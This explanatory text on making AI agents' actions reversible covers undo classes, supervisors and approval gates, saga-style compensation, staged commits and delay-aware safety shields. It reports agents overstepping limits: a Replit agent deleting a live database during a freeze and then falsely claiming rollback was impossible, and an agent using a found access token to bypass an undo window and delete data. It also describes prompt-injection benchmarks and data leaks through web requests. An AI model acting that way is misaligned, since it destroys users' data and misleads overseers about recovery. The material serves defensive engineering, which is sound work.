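Suppose an agent in an online shop mistakenly changes the price of a laptop to $4. Writing $400 back undoes the change if the old price was $400, but not if it was $450. The price is now $4 in both cases, so no fixed sequence of actions can restore the old price in both. But if the shop's software always saves the old price first, the two cases still differ after the change, and copying the saved price back works in both.

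This definition doesn't consider who is able to carry out the undo or what other people do in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A complete record of the prior state exists.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The first condition is met if an audit log shows the old price, but the agent may lack permission to restore it. If a customer has already bought the laptop for $4, correcting the price doesn't undo the sale.

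From these conditions, Waghmare and Sufi derive five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing outside the agent changes | reading rows from a database | act |
| R1, restorable | all three conditions hold | saving a new version of a project in Git, a version-control program | act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | a known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | creating a database table, which may leave a small trace when deleted | ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
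| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | closing a browser tab that may contain unsaved text | ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | sending a message to an outsider | never act without explicit authorization |

A call with several effects gets the highest class that applies, and an unrecognized call gets R4. Engineers can lower a private file edit to R1 if their software saves a copy of the file and confirms that the copy was saved before making the edit. They can't lower the class of a disclosure, because a backup can't undo it once someone has read the information.

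The classes apply only if the tool works as requested, and they don't measure harm. A compensable action can still hurt someone before the compensation takes effect.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They put 333 tools in R0, for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, for irreversible ones. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore classed as irreversible. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

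Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Of the 31 tools labeled restorable, one kept that label. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions. But it shows that people who know the classes well can disagree about them, for example over whether an automatic notification counts as a disclosure.

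The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to find where a gate based on the classes would have asked for approval. The benchmark's designers had planted malicious instructions in 949 of them. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of the 47. The gate would have stopped that call in all 29, while a simple rule requiring approval for writes but not reads would have stopped it in 18.

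The difference of 11 depends entirely on how the gate classifies opening a web page. A web address can contain data the agent has just read, so opening the page can send that data to the site's owner. The gate therefore treats opening a page as a possible disclosure once the agent has read any data, unless the site is on an approved list. When the researchers counted opening a page as ordinary reading, the gate also stopped only 18. The experiment supports checking web requests for leaks but provides little evidence for the other distinctions between classes.

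### When undoing destroys someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out actions and tried to undo them, sometimes after a simulated colleague had made a further change:

| Agent's action | Undo | No later change | After a colleague's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a text file | restore the saved copy | file restored | colleague's edit erased |
| Save a version in Git | step back one version | project restored, but an unfinished merge lost its markers | colleague's version removed from the branch, agent's version kept |
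| Create a database table | delete the table | restored, sometimes with an empty internal table left behind | colleague's new row erased |
| Change a database row | write the old value back if the row still has the agent's value | row restored | colleague's value kept |

In the third case, deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state. The undo succeeded by the planning definition, but it destroyed a colleague's work. A safe undo has to remove the agent's mistake and preserve any legitimate changes made since.

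Before undoing an agent's edit, software can protect later work by checking the file for changes and leaving it alone if it finds any. It can also merge the versions. In the text-file tests, merging removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the decision to a person.

In the browser tests, recovery depended on details that a supervisor may not know. After a tab was closed, reopening it restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. If the page had saved every keystroke locally, the text survived in all three.

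These small cases show that you can't tell from a tool's name alone whether its effects can be undone. The researchers chose them to test particular claims, so the results don't measure how often undo fails in practice.

### Looking for an undo before acting

A supervisor can look for a way to undo a tool call before approving it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests such a supervisor for customer-service agents. An expert first records whether and how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, the supervisor uses these records and the current state to build a sequence of steps that would undo it.

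Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in the record. A step that only compensates scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents a cost such as a cancellation fee. For example, if w is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the step scores 0.855. Irreversible steps score zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the supervisor blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or the sequence scores below 0.80.

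The score combines the expert's confidence in an undo with how much the undo restores, so an exact undo that the expert is only 80 percent sure about gets the same score as a compensation that is certain to work but loses 20 percent. The supervisor also never tries the undo, even on a copy, so it wouldn't detect a problem like the missing merge markers in Git unless the expert had recorded it.

Kang and colleagues tested six language models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, attempting 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The supervisor raised the average task reward, a measure of how well the agent completed its tasks, in eight combinations. On airline tasks, it raised the four weaker models' average rewards by 0.11 to 0.18 but lowered those of the two stronger models. On retail tasks, the stronger models' average rewards fell by about half, from 0.455 to 0.213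 and from 0.383 to 0.173.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, the researchers allowed only exact inverses. The airline records contain none, so the supervisor blocked almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, perhaps because a weak agent does better when it can change less.

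In retail, the supervisor most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request. The researchers didn't label the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment can't show how much harm the supervisor prevented.

### When the user changes the request

Reversibility also matters when the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose an agent has sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study how agents can adapt to such changes partway through a task. They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, reversible actions, compensable actions and irreversible actions.

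If an earlier action conflicts with the new request, its class determines the penalty for adapting. An action that changed nothing carries no penalty. A reversible action only has to be undone, while a compensable one also carries a further penalty that can't be avoided. An irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full. These results follow from the definitions, but they imply that a better language model can't remove the penalty once the agent has acted. Developers can reduce it by changing the tools or by leaving irreversible steps until later.

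Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. The agent goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed where it can, and replans. In the barbecue example, the agent kept eight steps of research and drafting and compensated for one.

The researchers compared this method with others in simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, using DeepSeek-V3. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5:

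| Response to the new request | Average quality | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Undo what is possible and start again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new request | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict saved a lot of work with DeepSeek-V3 and hardly affected quality. With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, going back scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the new request (2.08), while starting again scored 2.48. The tests used simulated tools, so they don't show how well compensation works with real services.

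This classification treats a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat it as irreversible if it goes to an outsider. The right classification depends on the email's content. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't make the recipient forget a list of salaries. A supervisor that classifies the email tool without checking the content will therefore misclassify one of these emails.

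### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had been building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to SaaStr, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin later wrote that Replit had no way to enforce such a freeze.

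The agent wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post from July 19: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The service's documentation, quoted by The Stack (2025), already said that a rollback included database changes.

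The deletion was serious and unauthorized, but Lemkin could reverse it. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data by not trying to restore it. A supervisor should get information about recovery from the storage system, preferably through a successful test restore, rather than from the agent.

That information also has to be kept up to date. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, among other changes. Its current documentation says that rolling back to one of the agent's checkpoints never affects the live database, which has its own recovery history. A supervisor that still used the 2025 rule would now rely on the wrong tool to restore the data.

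A case from April 2026 shows that the same action can be reversible through one interface and not through another. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command also deleted the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website. The agent instead used an access token it had found on the user's computer to send the command to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately.

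According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data but then restored it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the command had only made the backups look unavailable and that the 48-hour delay now applies to both interfaces.

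PocketOS couldn't have restored the data without Railway's staff, so the deletion fits R3 better than R4. Fortune (2026) reports that another developer, Alexey Grigorev, needed help from Amazon's cloud support after a coding agent erased a website's live database. A supervisor can't use such help as its fallback, because there is no way to know in advance whether the provider will succeed or how long recovery will take. Recovering the data also didn't undo the 30 hours of disruption for PocketOS's customers.

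### Blocking or escalating every irreversible action

Forbidding every irreversible action, or requiring a person's approval for each one, would block or delay routine work. Waghmare and Sufi classify sending a message as irreversible, but an agent that can't write to outsiders can't answer customers. Kang and colleagues' guide for writing records even classes a handover to a human agent as irreversible, so a supervisor that blocked every action in that class would block one of its own fallbacks.

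Asking a person each time keeps the agent useful but produces many requests. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a gate that asked about every action at R2 or above would have interrupted 651 of the 770 harmless runs that agents had completed successfully, or 85 percent, at least once. Given how readily Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, people who answer this many routine requests may well approve the rare harmful one too.

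The size of the potential harm matters as much as whether it can be undone. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's replies to customers contain a mistake that costs the shop $20. The expected loss is 20 cents per reply, probably less than the cost of having someone read it first. If a command to delete a live database has a 0.1 percent chance of being a mistake that costs $1 million, the expected loss is $1,000, so a few minutes of review are clearly worthwhile.

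Because the safety proof requires only that the next state be recoverable, a supervisor can allow some irreversible actions in advance within narrow limits. For example, it could let an agent reply to the person who wrote in, using only data from that person's account and sending at most 20 messages an hour. The supervisor can check the recipient and the message rate exactly, and it can control the data by giving the agent access to only that account. It would refer any message outside these limits to a human.

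### Irreversible omissions

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. Replit keeps seven days of recovery history for a live database by default. Suppose a faulty script damages customer records at noon on a Saturday, and an agent discovers the damage the following Friday evening. The supervisor blocks the restore until a person can approve it on Monday. By then the history from before the damage has expired, and Replit warns that lengthening the recovery period doesn't bring expired history back.

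Restoring at once might also have lost data. A restore replaces all the live data with the older version, and Replit's point-in-time recovery can't then go forward again. The restore would have erased the week's new orders unless someone had saved them separately. Both choices were therefore irreversible, so a rule against irreversible actions gave no basis for choosing between them. In practice, enforcing the rule with a gate on tool calls would have resulted in waiting, because waiting involves no call for the gate to block.

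To avoid this, engineers have to include waiting in the supervisor's model as an action that can let the history expire. Solving the model backward gives the last moment the supervisor can still act. The solution also favors actions that keep both options open. Replit lets users view old data without restoring it, so on Friday evening the agent could have copied the undamaged records to a separate file. The person could have decided on Monday how to combine them with the new orders.

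## Staging and undoing effects

An online shop can make an agent's price changes recoverable, without changing the agent, by saving each old price before the agent writes a new one. Engineers can do the same for many other actions by restoring a saved copy of the earlier state, pairing each action with another that compensates for it, or delaying the action's effect until a check has passed.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use a travel booking to show why no single method is enough. In a slightly altered version, an agent arranges a business trip in four steps:

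1. It places a refundable hold on a flight.
2. It books a hotel room, which costs $40 to cancel.
3. It emails a client to confirm the visit.
4. It tries to buy the ticket it has on hold, and the bank declines the payment.

The trip is now off, but the first three steps have already taken effect.

### Restoring a snapshot

Before the task starts, software can take a snapshot of the state the operator controls, such as the agent's files, the company's calendar and the agent's record of the conversation. If the task fails, the software can restore that state from the snapshot.

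In the example, the trip disappears from the calendar, but the hold, the room and the email remain because the snapshot didn't include the airline's, the hotel's or the client's computers. The restored agent has no record of these actions. Zhai and colleagues note that software can always restore an agent's context to an earlier state, but whether it can restore the outside world depends on what the agent did there.

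Even a local snapshot has to be complete. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 15 trials in which software tried to undo an agent's bad step. Git's ordinary restore command typically left 73 differences in the files, mostly because it ignores untracked files, and the agent could not resume properly in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 trials but didn't restore a changed file permission in the other three. Cordon has the agent work on a private copy of the files and discards the copy if the task fails. This worked in all 15 trials and typically took about four milliseconds.

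### Compensating in reverse order

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a method for database transactions that run so long that treating them as a single unit would slow the whole database down. A saga splits the work into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If step 4 fails, the system compensates for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if the agent had also booked an airport transfer through the hotel, it would have to cancel the transfer before the room.

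For the business trip, the agent would cancel the room for $40 and release the flight at no cost. It can't recall the email, though it can send a correction. By then, the client may have rearranged a day around the visit.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts sagas to agents whose steps nobody knows in advance. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log and compensates for each completed call. The log supplies the details needed, such as the confirmation number for cancelling a flight.

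SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, relies more on the language model. Kang and colleagues explain that the model writes the compensating actions when it plans the workflow. An unexpected failure can therefore force it to make a new plan. RAC works from a record of what happened, so it doesn't depend on predicting the failure. But it does need information on which tool undoes which. Developers can supply these pairs; otherwise RAC gets them from a language model, as it did in most of the tests.

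Perera and colleagues compared the systems on three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention, running each problem three times. RAC succeeded in eight of the nine runs and SagaLLM in four, while a plain agent failed in all nine. In the hardest problem, the third of three flight bookings always failed and the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none with GPT-5.4, so it still depended on the model even though it kept a log.

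The comparison with SagaLLM is weak evidence, since the researchers built RAC themselves and had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run. But one SagaLLM run shows a danger of repeated planning. With no limit on its computing budget, the system carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which could have incurred a fee on a real booking site.

RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no inverse. But an email tool usually has no inverse either, so RAC would assume that sending an email has no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi's classification instead treats any unrecognized call as irreversible.

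### Running a tool without settling its effect

Agent software commonly treats an action as final as soon as the tool returns a result. Atomix separates running a tool from settling its effect. It groups related calls into a transaction and handles each according to its type:

- It runs calls that it can compensate for, such as the flight hold and the hotel booking, immediately. The agent gets real confirmation numbers.
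- It delays local changes, such as edits to files, if the tool allows this.
- It holds calls that it can't undo, such as the email, and tells the agent that they are in a queue.

Once all the agent's calls have returned, Atomix closes the transaction to new actions. It waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish and checks that the information the agent relied on hasn't changed. It then either commits the transaction, which sends the email and makes the bookings final, or aborts it, which deletes the unsent email and compensates for the bookings.

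After the bank declines the payment, the three methods leave the trip in different states:

| Effect | Snapshot only | Compensation | Atomix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hold | remains until it expires | released | released |
| Hotel room | still booked | canceled for $40 | canceled for $40 |
| Email to client | sent | sent, then corrected | never sent |

Staging the hotel booking as well would save the $40, but the room might sell out before the transaction committed.

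Mohammadi and colleagues tested the methods on a workflow that ended with an email. In 500 trials, something happened that should have stopped the email, such as a tool failure or a timeout:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |
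| Atomix | 0 |

In matching trials where the emails should have gone out, every method delivered all 500. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. Atomix needs a correct description of each tool, which averages 17 lines of code. The fourth row shows what can happen when the description is wrong.

Atomix had less of an advantage in ordinary recovery. In a simulated shop, the researchers gave every tool call a 30 percent chance of a fault, far higher than in normal use. They counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or unfinished work. Atomix had 17 clean successes in 30 tasks and checkpoint restoration had 16, while none of the six other methods had more than two.

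Holding an email back doesn't help if nobody checks what it says. In another test, Atomix committed all 22 transactions that had completed normally but were wrong in substance. Adding a check before the commit stopped all 22.

### Cordon's commit rule

Cordon makes this check part of the rule for committing. Let T be everything the agent does for one task, E its outside effects, W its local writes and D its local deletions. Then

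commit(T) requires valid(T) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D)

The task is valid if it fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. The other two conditions ensure that a refusal can still work. Refusing to commit wouldn't bring back an effect in E that had already left, and it would leave the files half changed if Cordon couldn't reverse W and D.

Checking a whole task can reveal dangers that are not visible in any single call. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads error logs, writes a summary and prepares a message for a team chat. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the logs contain a secret access key that may end up in the message. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears word for word.

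Staging also lets the supervisor judge a command by its result, which people don't know when they approve a setup script from its name alone. In one test, an agent ran a routine-looking helper command that also changed the computer's remote-login settings. The change affected only the private copy, where Cordon found and blocked it.

The researchers built 45 risky workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of danger. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Imitations of the defenses stopped the effect in 14, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. Because the researchers designed the workflows around dangers that Cordon tracks, the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would catch real mistakes.

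Cordon did not noticeably hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Agents solved 90 percent of a set of customer-service tasks with it and 87.5 percent without it, and they solved every command-line task either way.

### Repeated payments and failed undos

Restoring an agent can cause a new error. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent paid again in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The bank was designed to reject duplicate reference numbers, but the restored agent generated a new number for each payment.

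The supervisor must therefore keep its record of outside effects separate from the snapshot. Zheng and colleagues propose that when a restored agent repeats a request, the supervisor should return the recorded reply instead of carrying out the request again. A language model would judge whether two requests mean the same thing. They have not yet built this part, and the model could misjudge.

A crash can also come after the payment but before the supervisor records it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general way to tie an arbitrary outside effect to an agent's checkpoint. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that records each effect before sending it, so every effect at least appears in the log. After a crash, though, the log may not show whether a payment went through, which is the same problem a timeout causes. The software in Zhang's *Agent libOS* (2026) marks such an effect as unknown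 and does not resend it automatically.

Compensation can fail too. Zhu and colleagues note that it is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. An agent may have permission to book a room but not to cancel one. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes that the permit for an action also include its compensation.

When Mohammadi and colleagues gave compensations a 30 percent chance of failing, 43 of 600 transactions left some effects in place. Atomix reported all 43 correctly. In a similar test with its reporting feature turned off, it recorded 36 such transactions as clean. An accurate report gives a person the chance to undo the remaining effects, for example by cancelling a hotel room.

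Staging has a related weakness when a transaction contains several irreversible effects. Atomix has to release them one at a time, so the email to the client may go out and a payment may then fail. Software outside the two services can't prevent this unless both services support a joint commit.

### Delays, replies and missing holds

In Cordon's tests, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds when the supervisor asked for approval and received it. An approver who is in a meeting would take much longer to respond. The flight hold may expire during the wait, or the hotel may cancel the room after the supervisor has approved the email. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) requires an approval to stay valid until the system uses it, so the supervisor has to check again or prevent the relevant facts from changing.

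Some tasks can't continue while a message is held back because, as Ligatti and colleagues noted, an unsent email gets no reply. If the agent must ask the client which day suits, the designer has to end one transaction with the question and start another when the reply arrives. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, use short transactions for data analysis, committing after each successful round of exploration, execution and validation. Short transactions let the work continue, but if they include outside effects, they release more of those effects before anyone knows whether the whole task will succeed.

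The hotel might also offer neither a hold nor a refund. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) observes that outside services usually give an agent little more than an idempotency key and a way to compensate. It argues that providers should accept a label for the whole task and be able to reverse everything done under it. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the current standard labels in tool descriptions can mark a tool as destructive but don't state what would undo its effects, who may undo them, what that would cost or how long the option lasts. Until providers change, the agent can pay more for a refundable room or wait to book until every other step has succeeded.

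Few researchers have worked on undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. The 27 include systems that only correct the agent's memory or reverse part of a workflow, and rollback of outside effects was rarer still. Many of the 435 works were about memory and had no outside effects to reverse, but 141 dealt with how agents act.

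### How much of the safety proof returns

Before a transaction commits, the supervisor's fallback is to abort it. For files and databases that the operator controls, this discards the agent's private copy and leaves the originals unchanged. Every state of the private copy is therefore recoverable, even if the agent has deleted everything in it. The induction proof works again for this part of the system, and the supervisor doesn't have to predict what each command will do.

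The proof still holds only if the agent cannot bypass the private copy and the original state stays safe while the agent works. The original state does not stay safe if a promised refund falls due in the meantime. Bookings that take effect immediately are recoverable only while their compensating actions still work and the operator can accept the cost.

Irreversible effects leave the recoverable set when the transaction commits, so the supervisor has to judge them correctly at that point. Holding them all until the commit reduces the number of judgments. If a task has 40 calls and each check has a 0.1 percent chance of letting something bad through, Wan and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 4 percent on the total risk from these checks. With a single check at the end, the bound is 0.1 percent, provided that judging the whole task is no more error-prone than judging one call.

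That may not be true, because the final check has more to examine, although it can examine finished results instead of proposals. Resubmitting a rejected task can also add to the risk, as it can for single actions. The check can use only the evidence available before the commit. If the user gave the agent the wrong date for the visit, the flight, hotel and email may all agree, and the mistake may become apparent only when the client replies.

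## Delayed observations and delayed consequences

If the client takes a week to point out the wrong date, the agent may have arranged several more trips using the same faulty calendar by then. The fifth premise of the safety proof rules out such delays by requiring the supervisor to finish its check, and the fallback to take effect, before the system leaves the recoverable set.

Delay can enter at three points. The monitor may receive old information about the state, an approved action may take effect long after the approval, or people may recognize the harm long after the effect. Engineers can allow for old information if they know how old it can be. They can also allow for many late effects, even without knowing how late they will be. Late recognition is much harder to guard against, because the supervisor may get no signal until the damage has spread.

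### Old readings

The car is again approaching the wall at 20 m/s. It can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and the supervisor checks every half second. With fresh readings and no knowledge of the policy's next move, the supervisor had to take over at 56.6 m. Now suppose that each reading of distance and speed is one second old. By the next check, 1.5 seconds will have passed since the reading, and the car may have been accelerating all that time:

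- In 1.5 seconds the car covers 20 × 1.5 + ½ × 3 × 1.5² = 33.4 m.
- Its speed rises to 24.5 m/s, and from that speed it needs 24.5² / (2 × 5) = 60.0 m to stop.

The supervisor must therefore take over when the reading is 33.4 + 60.0 = 93.4 m. A one-second lag in the brakes would use up as much road as a one-second lag in the sensors, because in both cases the car may accelerate for 1.5 seconds before a later decision can slow it.

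A supervisor working from an old reading can wait longer before taking over if it keeps a record of the commands it has passed since that reading. If the record shows that the car held its speed for the past second, the car is now 20 m closer to the wall than the reading shows and still doing 20 m/s. The supervisor can subtract 20 m and apply the ordinary threshold, so it doesn't have to take over until the reading shows 76.6 m. This works for a wall because it doesn't move, but a pedestrian may have stepped into the road since the reading, and the record of commands would not show this.

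### Shields that allow for the delay

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute a shield that handles both the car's own commands and other people's movements when observations arrive up to δ steps late. The shield stores the last state it has received and the δ actions the agent has taken since. From these, it computes every state the system could be in now, allowing for anything the environment might have done in the missing steps. It permits an action only if the agent could still stay safe from all of those states, even though observations will keep arriving late.

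A state can be recoverable with fresh observations but unrecoverable with delayed ones. For example, a car might be able to avoid a pedestrian on the right by steering left, and a pedestrian on the left by steering right. If the shield's observations are too old to show which side the pedestrian is on, no single action is safe in both cases, so the shield has to slow the car before it reaches such a state.

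The researchers' program first solves the game without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one, so the program can discard it before the next round. In the worst case, computing time still grows exponentially with the delay.

When the shield overrules the agent, several safe actions may be available. Cano Córdoba and colleagues choose the one with the best average score over all the states the system might be in. In their driving tests, the score was the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state. They also tried scoring each state by the longest delay under which it would remain safe. This second score directly targets interventions caused by delay, but it takes more computation and reduced interventions hardly any more than the first.

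The tests used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with its standard driver made more reckless. In one test, two cars approached an intersection with no traffic control, and the shield protected one of them while receiving late information about the other. The shield's model divided each car's distance from the crossing into 2 m steps and its speed into 1 m/s steps, giving about 1.1 million combinations. To allow for this rounding, the researchers overestimated how hard the cars could accelerate and underestimated how hard they could brake.

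The shield prevented a collision in every tested scenario. With longer delays it braked earlier and intervened for longer. It also tended to switch on and off several times during one approach, because it guarded against the worst the other driver could do and the other driver usually did something milder.

In another test, pedestrians could move 1 m in any direction every half second, so with a delay of three steps a pedestrian could be 3 m from the last known position. The car never broke its safety rule in this test either. But rounding errors occasionally put the system in a state for which the shield had no permitted action, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

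Computing the shield for the two cars took 13 seconds for a delay of one half-second step, 48 seconds for two steps and 167 seconds for three. Each added step multiplied the time by about 3.6. If that rate continued, computing the shield for a three-second delay would take roughly two hours. For the pedestrian, the time rose from 0.8 seconds without delay to 119 seconds with three steps. These times limit how long a delay and how detailed a model engineers can handle, but they don't slow the car's reactions, because the computer does this work before the car drives.

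The guarantee depends on every reading arriving within the delay limit δ. If one arrives later, the real state may not be among those the shield accounted for. Engineers can time-stamp every reading so that the supervisor at least detects when the limit has passed. The supervisor then needs a fallback that works without new information. A stored backup plan like the one in Mehmood and colleagues' design can serve, as long as the supervisor checked it against everything other people might do while the plan runs.

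A software agent can often deal with old information by waiting. If a bank's website shows payments up to a minute late, an agent that waits a minute before loading the page will see every payment it made before the wait. A car can't do this because it keeps moving while it waits.

Waiting doesn't help if other people keep making changes. In the database example, the shield permits a migration only if the snapshot is current. If the report on the snapshot is always a little old, and colleagues can write to the database at any time, the shield can never confirm that the snapshot is still current, so it would have to forbid all migrations. The migration tool could avoid the problem by locking the database and then checking the snapshot before starting.

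### Payments that haven't cleared

Sometimes the monitor's information is perfectly up to date but leaves out what is already on its way. Suppose an agent pays bills from an account that holds $1,000 and must never fall below $200. Each bill is $300. A payment clears three steps after approval, and nobody can cancel it. The agent proposes a payment at each of the first three steps:

| Step | Cleared balance | Monitor that reads only the cleared balance | Monitor that also counts pending payments |
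|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $700 would remain: approve | $700 would remain: approve |
| 2 | $1,000 | $700 would remain: approve | $400 would remain: approve |
| 3 | $1,000 | $700 would remain: approve | $100 would remain: block |

With the simpler monitor, the payments clear at steps 4, 5 and 6, and the balance ends at $100. That monitor would also have approved a fourth bill at step 4, because the cleared balance would still have been $700. The account would then have ended $200 overdrawn.

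The balance on the screen was correct at every step. After the third approval, the account still held $1,000 and wouldn't break the rule for another three steps. But as with the car 30 m from the wall, nothing the agent could do with this account would prevent the violation.

The monitor's mistake was to leave the pending payments out of the state. If b is the cleared balance and P is the total of all pending payments, the account is recoverable when

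b − P ≥ $200

With this definition, the induction proof works again. The fallback is to approve nothing more, which leaves b − P unchanged because b and P fall by the same amount when a payment clears.

The supervisor treats every payment as already spent, so this calculation gives the same answer however long payments take to clear, even if nobody knows the clearing time. But the supervisor can't safely count a deposit until it arrives.

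Counting every pending action as already done works for payments because a late payment can't do more damage than an immediate one, but it fails when the delay itself is the danger. Suppose a shop's stock will last three days and a new delivery may take four. The supervisor should count the order as delivered when checking whether the storeroom could overfill, and as missing when checking whether the stock could run out. If the delivery time has no known limit, no ordering rule can guarantee that the shop never runs out.

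The artificial pancreas's supervisor also needs a model of how much of each insulin dose is still to act and when it will act, rather than just a total.

A supervisor can count only the pending effects it has information about. It can log its own approvals, but it may not be notified of payments that a colleague has scheduled from the same account. Giving the agent a separate account, with its own limit at the bank, removes this uncertainty more reliably than better forecasts of colleagues' spending.

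### Dead ends and slow losses

Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues, who study reinforcement learning for medical treatment, call a state a dead end if a bad outcome is unavoidable from there, even if it comes much later. A patient in such a state may look stable for hours. The researchers used hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to estimate which treatments risk leading to a dead end.

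Dead ends are only some of the states outside the viability kernel. In the database example, scheduling a migration without a snapshot puts the system outside the kernel but not in a dead end, because the migration may still succeed.

Dead ends are a particular problem for monitors that learn from experience. When the account falls to $100 at step 6, the agent may be doing something else, such as reading an invoice. A monitor trained to predict whether the next step will break a rule would learn to flag whatever came just before the violation, and it would not flag the approval at step 3.

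A system can also reach an unrecoverable state through many small losses. Suppose a car has fuel for 100 km and 80 km of its route left. It can take four 5 km detours and still finish the route, but a fifth leaves it with fuel for 75 km and 80 km to go. A supervisor that checks only for collisions would allow all five detours, because none of them brings the car close to a collision.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this kind of failure in a simple highway simulator. They inserted faults into the commands that told a car where to go. Some made it skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area, and others used up the fuel it needed to finish. They ran each kind of supervisor 108 times:

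| Supervisor | Missions completed | Detection rate for infeasible missions | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Checks the mission's present state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicts the mission's future state | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The supervisor that checked the mission's current state detected many of the problems and intervened about 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than it did without a supervisor. It often intervened when the mission was already in serious trouble. Its fallback was to slow down and follow the lane, which can't restore fuel or return the car to a checkpoint it has passed. The predictive supervisor intervened less than a fifth as often and did much better, and it took less than a tenth of a millisecond per step.

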